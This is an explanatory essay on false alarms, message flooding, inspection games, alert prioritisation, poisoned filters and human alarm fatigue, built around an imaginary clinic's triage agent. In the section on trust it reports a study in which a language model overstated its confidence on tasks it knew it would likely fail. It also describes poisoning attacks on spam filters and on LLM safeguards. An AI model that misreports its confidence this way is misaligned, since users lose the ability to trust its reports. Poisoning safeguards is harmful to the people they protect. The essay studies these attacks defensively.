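The reasoning goes wrong when the flood stops. Suppose the agent starts with last month's counts of 5 genuine messages and 995 fakes, and the attacker sends 1,506 more fakes between Monday and Thursday. The agent's estimate of the chance that a message is genuine drops just below 1 in 501. On Friday the true rate is back to 0.5%, but the agent still ignores every message. One confirmed emergency would raise the estimate to about 1 in 418, and the agent would start responding again, but it can't confirm an emergency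 while it ignores every message. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes the same problem in a model of people who delegate tasks to an AI system, where the user can find out whether the system can do a task only by letting it try. The clinic's agent can recover if it keeps checking a few messages at random, however low its estimate falls.

A small fee per message can make flooding unprofitable. Suppose the attacker gains 1,000, in the clinic's units, if one real alarm goes unanswered. If messages are free, a flood of any size is profitable. At 0.1 per message, the 1,505 extra fakes cost about 150, so that flood is still profitable, but the 67,000 needed against an agent that can check cost about 6,700. At 1 per message, neither flood is profitable, and the five genuine senders pay 5 in total. A wait or a form could replace the fee, though anything that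 slows a hoaxer also slows someone who is with a real patient.

### Free words and costly signals

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that don't in themselves affect anyone's payoff. In *Lecture 3* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) contrasts cheap talk with signals, which are actions that have consequences of their own, such as going to college.

If the agent sends a nurse whenever a message contains the word "collapse", pranksters will write "collapse" too. Once they use it as often as genuine senders do, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the agent has only the base rate to rely on. Switching to another word doesn't help, because pranksters can copy that as well. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model of such "cheap talk" in 1982. As Arghal and colleagues summarise it, messages carry less information as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, and eventually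 carry none.

Most of the clinic's senders are somewhere in between. A patient with a sore throat may exaggerate to get a call back sooner, but doesn't want an ambulance. So the agent can still learn something from whether a patient writes "please ring me" or "send an ambulance", even if everyone overstates how ill they are.

A costly signal can separate honest senders from dishonest ones if it costs honest senders less, relative to what each side stands to gain. Economists call the formal version of this condition single-crossing, and *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994), a handbook chapter, has a section on it. For the clinic, the signal might be a few seconds of live video. A bystander can film the patient at a cost of 1. A prankster would have to stage the scene at a cost of 50 for a joke worth 20, and so wouldn't bother. But a thief who expects to get drugs worth 5,000 would stage it.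 So the same video can be good evidence for a request to send a nurse but poor evidence for a request to unlock the drug store.

Signals like this can also lose their value over time. If software brings the cost of a convincing fake video below 20, pranksters will send videos too. Some genuine senders can't send a video because they are giving chest compressions, so the agent shouldn't treat a missing video as proof of a hoax.

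### Trust that a sender means to spend

A long record of true reports doesn't guarantee that a sender will stay honest, even though it looks harder to fake than a video. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Accuracy benefits the sender by building credibility, and in some situations the sender then benefits from exploiting that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the typical pattern in such models, in which the sender builds trust early and destroys it by exploiting it later.

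A record of true reports is evidence of a sender's good motives only if an enemy would have been tempted to lie in some of them. Suppose the agent thinks a regular sender is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy. If enemies lied half the time, each true report would double the odds that the sender is a friend, and five of them would raise the probability from 50% to 97%. But an enemy who is waiting for a big occasion to lie tells the truth about small matters every time, just as a friend would. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and after five of them the probability is still 50%.

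The agent can still believe the sixth small report, since both a friend and an enemy would tell the truth about it. It should be warier if the sixth message asks for far more than the first five did. A cautious rule is that a reputation should never give a sender access to anything worth more than the effort of building it. If a sender put $100 worth of work into twenty accurate reports of blocked drains, those reports shouldn't unlock anything worth more than $100 to a thief.

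An adversary can also cultivate a reputation for being harmless. Bils and colleagues model a spy who may have secret intelligence and waits to use it, appearing ignorant so that the target acts more openly. A hoaxer might similarly send crude fakes for weeks, until the agent stops checking them closely, and then send a convincing one.

An agent that assumes senders are honest gives them a reason to lie. In the game that Arghal and colleagues analyse, an AI system privately knows whether it will probably succeed at a task, reports high or low confidence, and earns a fee if the user delegates. If the user takes reports as honest, a failure after a confident report looks like bad luck rather than bluffing, so the system can bluff safely and does so. They prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium of their two-round game, meaning that a system expected to be honest could always do at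 least as well by bluffing. They also put a language model in the system's place and told it which tasks it would probably fail. It reported high confidence on 56% of those tasks. They estimate that its reporting destroyed 68% of the gains from delegating, mostly because the reports had become less informative, which the user could not fix by being more suspicious. The clinic would create the same incentive if its agent treated every false report from a trusted sender as an honest mistake.

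### Checks that a sender cannot predict

If the agent checks predictably, an adaptive sender will fake whatever the agent doesn't check. Inspection games model this problem. In the simplest one, a known sender makes a genuine or fake request, and the agent either calls reception first or responds at once. Calling lowers the agent's payoff by 5 and always exposes a fake. A successful fake raises the sender's payoff by 20, and a failed one lowers it by 180, for example because the clinic bans them from a service they use.

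| | Sender is honest | Sender fakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent checks** | Clinic pays 5, sender gets 0 | Clinic pays 5, sender loses 180 |
| **Agent responds at once** | Clinic pays 0, sender gets 0 | Clinic pays 200, sender gains 20 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the agent always checks, the sender stops faking, so checking becomes a waste and the agent stops. The sender then gains by faking again. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching. If the agent checks a share q of requests, the sender is indifferent when 20 × (1 − q) = 180 × q, which gives q = 10%. If the sender fakes a share r, the agent is indifferent when 200 × r = 5, which gives r = 2.5%.

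In this game, the right rate of checking depends only on the sender's payoffs, and the rate of faking depends only on the clinic's. Doubling the price of a call to 10 would double the fakes to 5%. A much harsher penalty would let the agent check less but would leave the fakes at 2.5%. The number of past fakes doesn't appear in either formula, so a run of fakes matters only if the agent learns something from it about what the sender gains or fears.

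The clinic does far better if it can commit to a checking rate in advance and let the sender see it. At 11%, the sender loses an average of 2 per fake, so a sender who cares only about these payoffs never fakes. The clinic then loses 0.55 per request on calls, compared with an average of 5 when both sides choose at random. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The clinic has to keep to the rate it commits to, and agents built on language models tend to stop checking once they are used to a task, so an ordinary program with a random-number generator should decide which requests to check.

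In real conflicts, one side's loss is rarely just the other's gain. Dritsoula et al. (2017) model an attacker who weighs the benefit of an attack against the penalty for being detected, and a defender who weighs catching attacks against raising false alarms. The penalty of 180 is also optimistic for an inbox that anyone can write to. If the worst the clinic can do is block an address, and a new one costs 5, the agent has to check 80% of requests to deter fakes. If a new address is free, it has to check every request.

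### Discarding a bad name

Reputation scores have the same weakness, because a sender with a bad record can start again under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. An agent can remove most of the advantage by setting its initial trust in a new sender to the share of past first messages that were genuine, instead of to 50%. But an attacker who uses a new address for every fake request can lower that share too.

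If 100 of the clinic's messages each month come from new senders and 2 of those are genuine, the rate of genuine messages among newcomers is 2%, ten times the action threshold. Another 902 fakes, each from a new address, would bring the total to 1,000 fakes for 2 genuine messages and lower the rate to the threshold. The clinic's regular senders would keep their good records, but the agent would now ignore the bystander in the car park, who has never written to the clinic before.

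Giving newcomers no more trust than known hoaxers would make a new name useless to a hoaxer, but it would be terrible for strangers who report emergencies. The clinic could make both whitewashing and flooding harder by making names harder to get, for instance by asking for a working phone number. It could also let trust in strangers fall and check their messages by calling reception, which is worth doing even when a message is very doubtful. Neither measure stops an attacker from taking over an account with a good record.

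### Which alerts to check first

When there are too many alerts to check, a defender can reduce the expected damage by choosing partly at random. If the defender always starts with the most dangerous kind, an attacker who knows this can choose an attack that sets off a less dangerous kind. Suppose there are two kinds of alert and the defender has time to check only one. An undetected attack does 3 units of damage if it sets off the first kind and 1 unit if it sets off the second. If the defender always checks the first kind, the attacker always uses the second and does 1 unit of damage. If the defender instead picks at random, checking the first kind three-quarters of the time, the expected damage is 0.75 units whichever attack the attacker chooses.

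*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) extends this reasoning to many kinds of alert. The defender assigns a probability to each possible order of priority, draws one order at random, and investigates alerts in that order until the budget runs out. The attacker knows the probabilities but not which order was drawn. The test case was a hospital's record system, in which staff might look up patients without a good reason. Over five working days, 14,531 users opened records about 8.5 million times and set off 863,989 alerts, for example because an employee had the same surname as the patient. Finding the best probabilities is NP-hard, so exact methods become impractically slow as the number of kinds of alert grows. A faster, approximate method came close to the best solution on small problems. With seven kinds of alert, it took less than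 17 seconds, while the exact method took more than 9 minutes.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, added a cap on the share of the budget each kind of alert could use, and compared this method with simpler policies on records from the same hospital. Checking the most damaging kind first did very poorly, because attackers could predict it. With their method, a budget that covered less than a quarter of the average number of alerts was enough to deter every attacker in the model. The attackers were simulated and the researchers chose the payoffs, so the ranking of the policies is more informative than the exact figures.

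Attackers may also adjust as they go. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) assumed an attacker who sees all the open alerts, the defender's past checks and the current policy. They trained an attacker and a defender against each other by trial and error, adding each side's best reply to a growing pool of strategies. One test used Suricata, a widely used intrusion detector, on recorded network traffic scaled up to about 92,000 false alerts every half hour, with a defender who could investigate around 1,000. The trained randomized policy did 50% better than spreading checks evenly over the kinds of alert, and an even spread did much better than Suricata's own fixed priorities. In a second test, on card fraud, two earlier game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse than an even spread, because they set the defender's plan one period at a time while the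 attacker planned ahead. But one of the older methods beat the trained policy by 8% when the defender's budget was small and the attacker naively went for the biggest gains.

All this work takes the ordinary number of false alerts as given. Yan and colleagues say the chance of attackers manipulating it is almost zero, which is reasonable for hospital staff, since extra snooping would expose them, but plainly wrong for an open inbox. Their caps would still help there. If reception can take 1,000 calls and the agent checks reports of collapses first, a flood of such reports uses up every call. A cap of 600 on those checks keeps 400 calls for everything else, but makes the agent less likely to check a real collapse.

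### Decoys and tired operators

Attackers can flood an intrusion detector with harmless decoys that set off alerts, and hide a real attack among them. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, compare this to flooding a web server with requests, except that the scarce resource is an operator's attention. In their model, the operator can't tell from the alerts which attacks are real, so they have to inspect each alert. Longer inspections are more accurate, but each new alert cuts the previous inspection short. Without help, the operator's risk grows as alerts arrive faster and as each one takes longer to judge.

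Their remedy is to highlight only some alerts, such as every second or every fifth, and leave the rest uninspected. Highlighting fewer alerts gives the operator more time for each but lets more real attacks through. Ignoring some alerts, but not too many, gave the lowest risk. A related model, *RADAMS* (2021), also accounts for the operator's expertise and stress, and tones down alerts based on their category.

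These results come from simulated operators, and Huang and Zhu's attacker doesn't react to the highlighting. An attacker who noticed that the operator looked at every fifth alert could time the real attack to fall between those alerts. Choosing the highlighted alerts at random would prevent this. An AI agent may not tire as an operator does, but when its calls or computing budget run short, it too must choose between many quick checks and a few careful ones.

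### Poisoned filters

A flood can do more lasting harm if the filter learns from it. Suppose local detail, such as the stuck barrier, appears in 2 of the clinic's 5 genuine messages and in 20 of its 995 fakes. A message with such detail then has about a 9% chance of being genuine, high enough for the agent to act at once. If an attacker adds 400 fakes with local detail, only 2 in 422 such messages are genuine, or about 0.5%. Although the agent has labelled every fake correctly, its best clue has become nearly worthless.

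Security researchers call this poisoning, and in 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed that it worked well against SpamBayes, a popular filter that learned from its users' mail. SpamBayes scored each word by how often it had appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combined the scores to sort messages into legitimate, spam and unsure. The filter correctly learned the attack messages as spam, but they contained so many ordinary words that it began to treat those words as signs of spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would be better off without it.

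The 1% figure understates the attacker's influence because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

A narrower version of the attack aimed to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues tried it on 20 target messages, using 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who could guess only 30% of a target's words still changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The attack can leave the user's other mail mostly unaffected, so the user may never notice. The clinic's equivalent would be an agent that works normally except when someone reports a collapse in the car park.

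*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) extended the idea to another common type of classifier, assuming the worst case, in which the attacker knows both the learning method and the training data. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) described attacks on the safeguards that screen requests to language models. An attacker can use specially written prompts, or corrupt the data for a safeguard's further training, to make it block legitimate requests as harmful. Tests that look only for harmful output would miss this attack because it produces no dangerous content. The paper calls for developers to test safeguards for false positives as well.

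### Limiting what a flood can teach

One of the two defences that Nelson and colleagues tried holds back suspect training data. Before the filter learns from a message, the defender trains small test filters with and without it and compares their mistakes on a sample of known mail. This caught every message in the broad attack and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not tell the targeted attack from ordinary spam, because that attack affects how the filter treats a future message that isn't in the sample. The clinic could run a similar test by keeping its confirmed emergencies and checking after each update that the agent would still respond to them. After a year it would have about 60, enough to protect the common kinds of emergency but not a kind the clinic had never seen.

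The other defence adjusts the filter's cut-offs, so that if an attack raises every score, the filter still goes by which messages score highest. With this defence, legitimate mail never ended up in the spam folder. But even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the mail, nearly all the spam was marked "unsure", and the user had to sort it by hand. For the clinic, that would be safe as long as someone had time to check the unsure messages.

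Capping each source's influence limits a flood more directly. If the agent counts at most 10 messages a month from any sender when it estimates the base rate, the faulty monitor's 600 fakes count as 10, and the total falls from 995 to about 405. An attacker with one address can add only 10 more. Raising the total to 2,500 would take about 210 addresses, so the cap protects less when new addresses are easier to get. Capping the length or weight of each message would also have weakened the attack on SpamBayes.

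Another option is a robust estimate, which a few extreme values can't move far. Tong and colleagues learn the normal number of false alerts from past logs and suggest robust methods if attackers may have tampered with those logs, though they didn't test this. The clinic could use the median of its weekly counts. Three ordinary weeks of 249 fakes and one flooded week of 1,754 have a mean of about 625 but a median of 249. The attacker would have to flood at least half the weeks to move the median far.

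The agent should apply such methods only to the fakes. Many robust methods discard unusual data, and in an inbox where 5 messages in 1,000 are genuine, the genuine messages are the unusual ones. A rule that dropped the strangest 1% of messages could remove every real emergency from the agent's record. The median describes normal weeks, so during a flood the agent needs the current rate to decide how to use its calls. It should return to the long-run rate when the flood ends.

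## Laboratory experiments on people and false alarms

Psychologists have studied reactions to false alarms since at least the early 1980s. Shlomo Breznitz, who published a book on the subject in 1984, ran experiments in which volunteers expected something unpleasant, learned that it wouldn't happen, and later faced the same threat again. They reacted less strongly the second time, which Breznitz called the false alarm effect. The first experiments used a simple threat, and later ones let people protect themselves or gave them another task to do.

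Among other things, Breznitz measured fear, which is a poor guide to belief. Someone who has waited through one cancelled threat may be calmer the next time because the waiting is familiar, even if they think the threat is just as likely to be real. Later researchers mostly measured how often and how quickly people responded to alarms.

### Probability matching

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 undergraduates with alarms during a demanding coordination task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none. In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney cite research suggesting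 that people match probabilities instinctively but can overrule the instinct.

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms does worse than a simpler rule if the alarms all look alike and both kinds of error are equally bad. If 25 alarms in 100 are true, a person who ignores them all is right 75 times. A person who responds to 25 of them at random will respond to about 6 true alarms and ignore about 56 false ones, which makes 62 or 63 right decisions.

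| Share of alarms that are true | Right if never responding | Right if matching | Right if always responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |

Matching is still a poor strategy when costs are unequal. When alarms look alike, each extra response changes the expected cost by the same amount, so if one more response is worthwhile, responding to every alarm is too. At the imaginary clinic, an agent that matched would respond to 5 random messages in 1,000, for an expected cost of about 498,500 a month. Ignoring every message would cost 500,000, and responding to all of them would cost 199,000.

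A group's average response rate can also look like matching when few of its members match. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm flagged containers that might be faulty. The share of true alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. In the groups where it was 50% or less, the average response rates looked like matching. But of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored at least 90% of the alarms, 3 responded to nearly all of them, and only 16 fell in between. The last 16 tended to respond more often than matching would require, for example to 20% of alarms when 10% were true.

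These students had practised on 100 trials and then received the exact error rates, which may be why more of them settled on responding to every alarm or to none than in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues. Averages could also mislead anyone who tests an AI agent. An agent that responds to 30% of messages over many runs may be ignoring every message in most runs and responding to every message in the rest.

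### Compliance and reliance

False alarms may also change what people do when an alarm is silent. Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (getting on with other work when it doesn't). If a smoke detector goes off whenever there is a fire but also whenever someone makes toast, its owner has good reason to doubt the alarm but no reason to check for smoke when it is quiet. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed fires should reduce only reliance.

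Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was hard to read. In half of the 80 main trials, the gauge left its safe range and the students had to press a key. One group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials:

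- The false-alarm-prone alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure.
- The miss-prone alarm never went off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

The students knew which kind of error to expect. When an alarm correctly signalled a failure, they took 1.69 seconds to respond if it was prone to false alarms, 0.37 seconds if it was prone to misses, and 0.41 seconds if it was perfect. False alarms therefore harmed compliance but misses did not.

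Misses reduced reliance on the alarm, as expected, but so did false alarms. Even before any alarm sounded, students with the false-alarm-prone version tracked the target less accurately than those with a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students were watching the gauge, even though their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have trusted its silence. Students with the false-alarm-prone version were also worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm. One possible reason is that false alarms are easy to notice and annoying, so people come to think of the whole system as faulty. Another is that the frequent alarms were distracting.

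Each group had only about eight students, and other experiments had different results. Manzey and colleagues saw no sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but in their experiments the alarm's silence was also most reliable in the groups with the most false alarms, which could have hidden such an effect. They list an experiment by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, among the results that challenge the idea that reliance and compliance are independent. If false alarms do reduce reliance, many fake messages could lead the clinic's staff to check the car park on days when the inbox is quiet.

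### The 70% estimate

If an alarm can make people do worse than they would without one, there should be a level of accuracy below which it isn't worth having. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon put this at about 70% in 2007. According to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) in *Separation Management*, Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each one by whether the automated aid had significantly helped, significantly harmed or made no clear difference. They fitted a straight line to the scores, and it crossed from harm to benefit at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

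Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect. They estimated a crossover of 65% from 34 comparisons in 12 studies, but the confidence interval was 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies found any harmful effects, and both came from one research group that used similar tasks. Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover without those two studies.

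The 70% is the share of all the aid's verdicts that are right, including the times when it is correctly silent, so the estimate doesn't mean that an agent should ignore a channel unless 70% of its messages are genuine. If a filter flags 100 of the clinic's 1,000 messages and catches all 5 genuine ones, it is right about 905 messages. Its reliability is therefore 90.5%, even though 95% of its flags are false.

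Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the share of alerts that were true and how much an aid helped. In one study they included, only 23% of the aid's alerts were true, but people still did much better at a visual search task with it than without it. They also found that measured reliability can depend heavily on which cases are counted. Software that warns air traffic controllers of aircraft on course to come too close together was more than 72% reliable if they included a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, and less than 39% reliable if they included none.

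The kind of error also matters. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, tested an alarm that caught only 68.75% of faults but gave no false alarms. Students using it still caught more faults than students without an alarm, but they had to pay more attention and did relatively worse on another task. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, warnings that were 80% reliable helped people spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner when the errors were only in timing, but didn't help when the errors included false alarms. The two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not be the only reason.

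### Rare targets

An agent that reads every message is more like a baggage screener, who has to find rare dangerous items without being told where to look, than like someone answering an alarm. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, now called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in their simulated baggage search quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In later experiments, miss rates have risen from about 10% to 30% or 40%. Radiologists also search for rare targets, since breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

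People might miss rare targets because they stop looking too soon, or because they require stronger evidence before reporting one. In the clinic's inbox, the first would mean closing a message after reading the subject line, and the second would mean reading the whole message but not believing it.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say that nothing was there, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

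Some of this shift is correct, because the optimal criterion rises as targets become rarer. But people could easily shift too far at an airport, where missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag.

Eye tracking can distinguish targets that people never looked at from targets they looked at and rejected. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 32 students search for two rare shapes among similar ones. The students missed 32% of the targets in ordinary trials. They never looked at the target in about 18% of the trials that had one, and in the other 14% they looked at it but didn't report it. Both kinds of miss were common, but the experiment had no condition with common targets, so it can't show which kind increases when targets become rare.

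Other researchers explain the low prevalence effect differently. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that early stopping does not cause the effect when people search moving displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. An AI agent may not have such lapses, but it could still change how much evidence it requires or stop reading early.

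### Checking the evidence

Manzey and colleagues almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect by letting people check the evidence behind an alarm. In their second experiment, 80 students could open an image that always showed whether the suspect container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, the students checked nearly all the alarms, and nobody ignored 90% or more. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds in a third experiment made little difference.

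The problem returned in a fourth experiment, in which students had another task to do at the same time. When 10% of alarms were true, students ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. People may therefore ignore alarms because they lack time to check them rather than because they are convinced the alarms are false.

Under the experiment's scoring, many of the checks were barely worth making. If an alarm had a 10% chance of being true, ignoring it earned 1.6 points on average and checking it earned 2, while each order for supplies earned 1.5. A check was therefore a waste if it kept the student from completing more than about a quarter of an order. In the groups with 50% or fewer true alarms, students who could check completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Perhaps they felt that a miss in a chemical plant was worse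 than the scoring made it. At the clinic, where a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, that much checking would be sensible.

### Graded alarms

An alarm that nobody can check can still indicate how likely it is to be true. Suppose 20 of 100 alarms are true, and missing a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one. If all the alarms look the same, the best policy is to ignore them all, which gives 80 right decisions. If the system can instead divide them into 25 red alarms, 17 of them true, and 75 yellow alarms, 3 of them true, responding only to red gives 89 right decisions and catches 17 of the 20 emergencies.

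Manzey and colleagues suggest such graded alarms, also called likelihood alarms, and report that these alarms have significantly improved decisions when people had no other information. They can help only if the grades reflect real evidence. Bliss and colleagues used green, yellow and red alarms, but the colours showed urgency, and an urgent alarm isn't necessarily more likely to be true.

### Feedback and rewards

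Feedback after every decision can make people miss more targets. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards saying "nothing there" was larger in experiments that gave feedback after each trial. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that "nothing there" was correct, which may reinforce the habit of saying it. Summaries after a block of trials had no clear effect, but the evidence came from a single publication.

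Without feedback, the bias can reverse when people classify items one at a time. As one category becomes rarer, they start to include more doubtful cases in it. But the clinic can't withhold feedback, because its agent needs confirmed outcomes to estimate the base rate. The clinic could give the agent periodic summaries that list both the emergencies it missed and the fakes it closed.

Several experiments have tried to push people's criteria back towards saying "yes". In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people who received falsely bad feedback raised more false alarms than a control group, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they could tell targets from other items. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal,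 though a target's rarity affected performance more than its reward did.

### Inserting known targets

Another remedy is to plant targets that the organisers already know about. Many countries require airport screening systems to project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

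Becker and colleagues added 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones. For 50 of their 102 participants, every added trial had a target, and these trials were scattered at random among the ordinary ones. The other 52 did the added trials in a single block halfway through, with targets in half of them. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the added trials, and neither raised more false alarms. But in a second experiment, with 160 participants and two kinds of target, people who saw added targets of only one kind got better at finding that kind and no better at finding the other. This may be because, as eye tracking in the third experiment showed, people looked first at items that resembled the targets they had seen most often. They didn't examine more items overall.

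If the same were true of people at the clinic, test messages about collapsed patients would help them notice real collapses but not a gas leak, so the tests would need to cover many kinds of emergency. A further experiment suggested that inserted targets work by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback alone. An agent should therefore leave test messages out of its count of genuine ones, or it will overestimate the base rate.

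*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan, so inserting them is not always the best use of effort.

Changing the question can help more than changing the targets. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but people had to pick something in every trial, even when no target was present. When other researchers added a second question, asking whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned. People could evidently still rank the items well when they had become reluctant to say "yes". This is another reason for the clinic's agent to rank its messages before it decides which to believe.

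### Short tasks and small stakes

Most participants in these experiments were students, and their mistakes lost them a few points or euros. They didn't risk losing a patient or a job, or angering anyone by sending an ambulance to an empty car park, and either risk could change how much evidence people ask for. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the low-prevalence effect, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, so the effect isn't confined to inexperienced people. But a session of an hour or so can't show how five years of false alarms affect a nurse.

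Laboratory alarms are also true far more often than the clinic's messages. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, most low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials. Even in the hardest condition that Manzey and colleagues gave students, one alarm in ten was true. At the clinic's rate of 0.5%, a participant would have to judge 1,000 messages to see about 5 genuine ones, and one more miss would raise their miss rate by 20 percentage points.

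The false alarms in these experiments came from simulated machines whose error rates the researchers had fixed. No sender watched how the students responded, copied the features of true alarms, or tried to wear the students down. The students also had no reason to wonder whether someone had sent an alarm to get them to unlock something.

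## Field studies of hospitals, weather warnings and security alerts

Hospital monitors, tornado warnings, air traffic alerts and intrusion detectors all produce many false alarms, mostly without anyone trying to deceive. People who work with these systems leave many alarms unanswered. Researchers have more difficulty showing that false alarms are the reason, because they can't assign false alarms at random in an intensive care unit as they can in a laboratory.

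### What counts as false in a hospital

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure or blood oxygen crosses a set limit. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine et al., 2016) reports the share of these alarms that were actionable, meaning that they warranted special attention or treatment. The share was 1% on a children's ward, 3% to 13% in children's intensive care, under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, and 20% to 36% on adult wards.

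Unlike the clinic's fakes, many of the other alarms were accurate but needed no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed alarms at a children's hospital and judged separately whether each was valid (the monitor had read the patient correctly) and whether it was actionable. In intensive care, 76% were valid but only 13% were actionable. On a general ward, the figures were 39% and 1%. The false-alarm rate in intensive care was therefore 24% if "false" means invalid, or 87% if it means not actionable.

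Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, counted an alarm as false only if the monitor recorded an event that hadn't happened. Even by that definition, 79.5% of alarms in an Iranian intensive care unit were false at the start of their study. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* takes this as a sign that many were unwarranted, though a brief drop in oxygen can be real.

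A nurse has reason to doubt a monitor's next reading after 99 invalid alarms, but not after 99 valid alarms that needed no treatment. From the valid alarms, the nurse has learned that this patient's heart rate often crosses the limit harmlessly.

### How fast nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues recorded 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours. For each alarm that could have been critical, they measured how long a nurse outside the room took to come in, or to look through a door or window, and counted the non-actionable alarms that the child had set off in the previous two hours. The modelled times below come from a curve fitted to all the responses.

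| Non-actionable alarms in the past two hours | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, median | Ward, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 2.8 min | 9.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 5.3 min | 11.6 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 8.5 min | 8.3 min | 15.6 min |

The modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. But the ward's median response time was shortest after the most alarms, and the increase there came from the slowest responses. A quarter of ward responses took longer than 57 minutes after 80 or more alarms, compared with 18 minutes after fewer than 30. The bottom row also includes only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

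Bonafide and colleagues call this result consistent with alarm fatigue, but they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. Eighty alarms in two hours is one every 90 seconds, so a nurse who walked to the room for each one could do little else. A nurse might also have found a loose sensor on that child and rightly expected it to cause the next alarm. Because the count covers only one patient's alarms, the delay could reflect sensible learning about one source, as when the clinic's agent learns to discount its faulty device.

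Paine and colleagues found only one other study that compared the number of alarms with response times. In that study, Terri Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no detectable difference. These results are consistent with nurses being overloaded, but not with nurses disbelieving the alarms.

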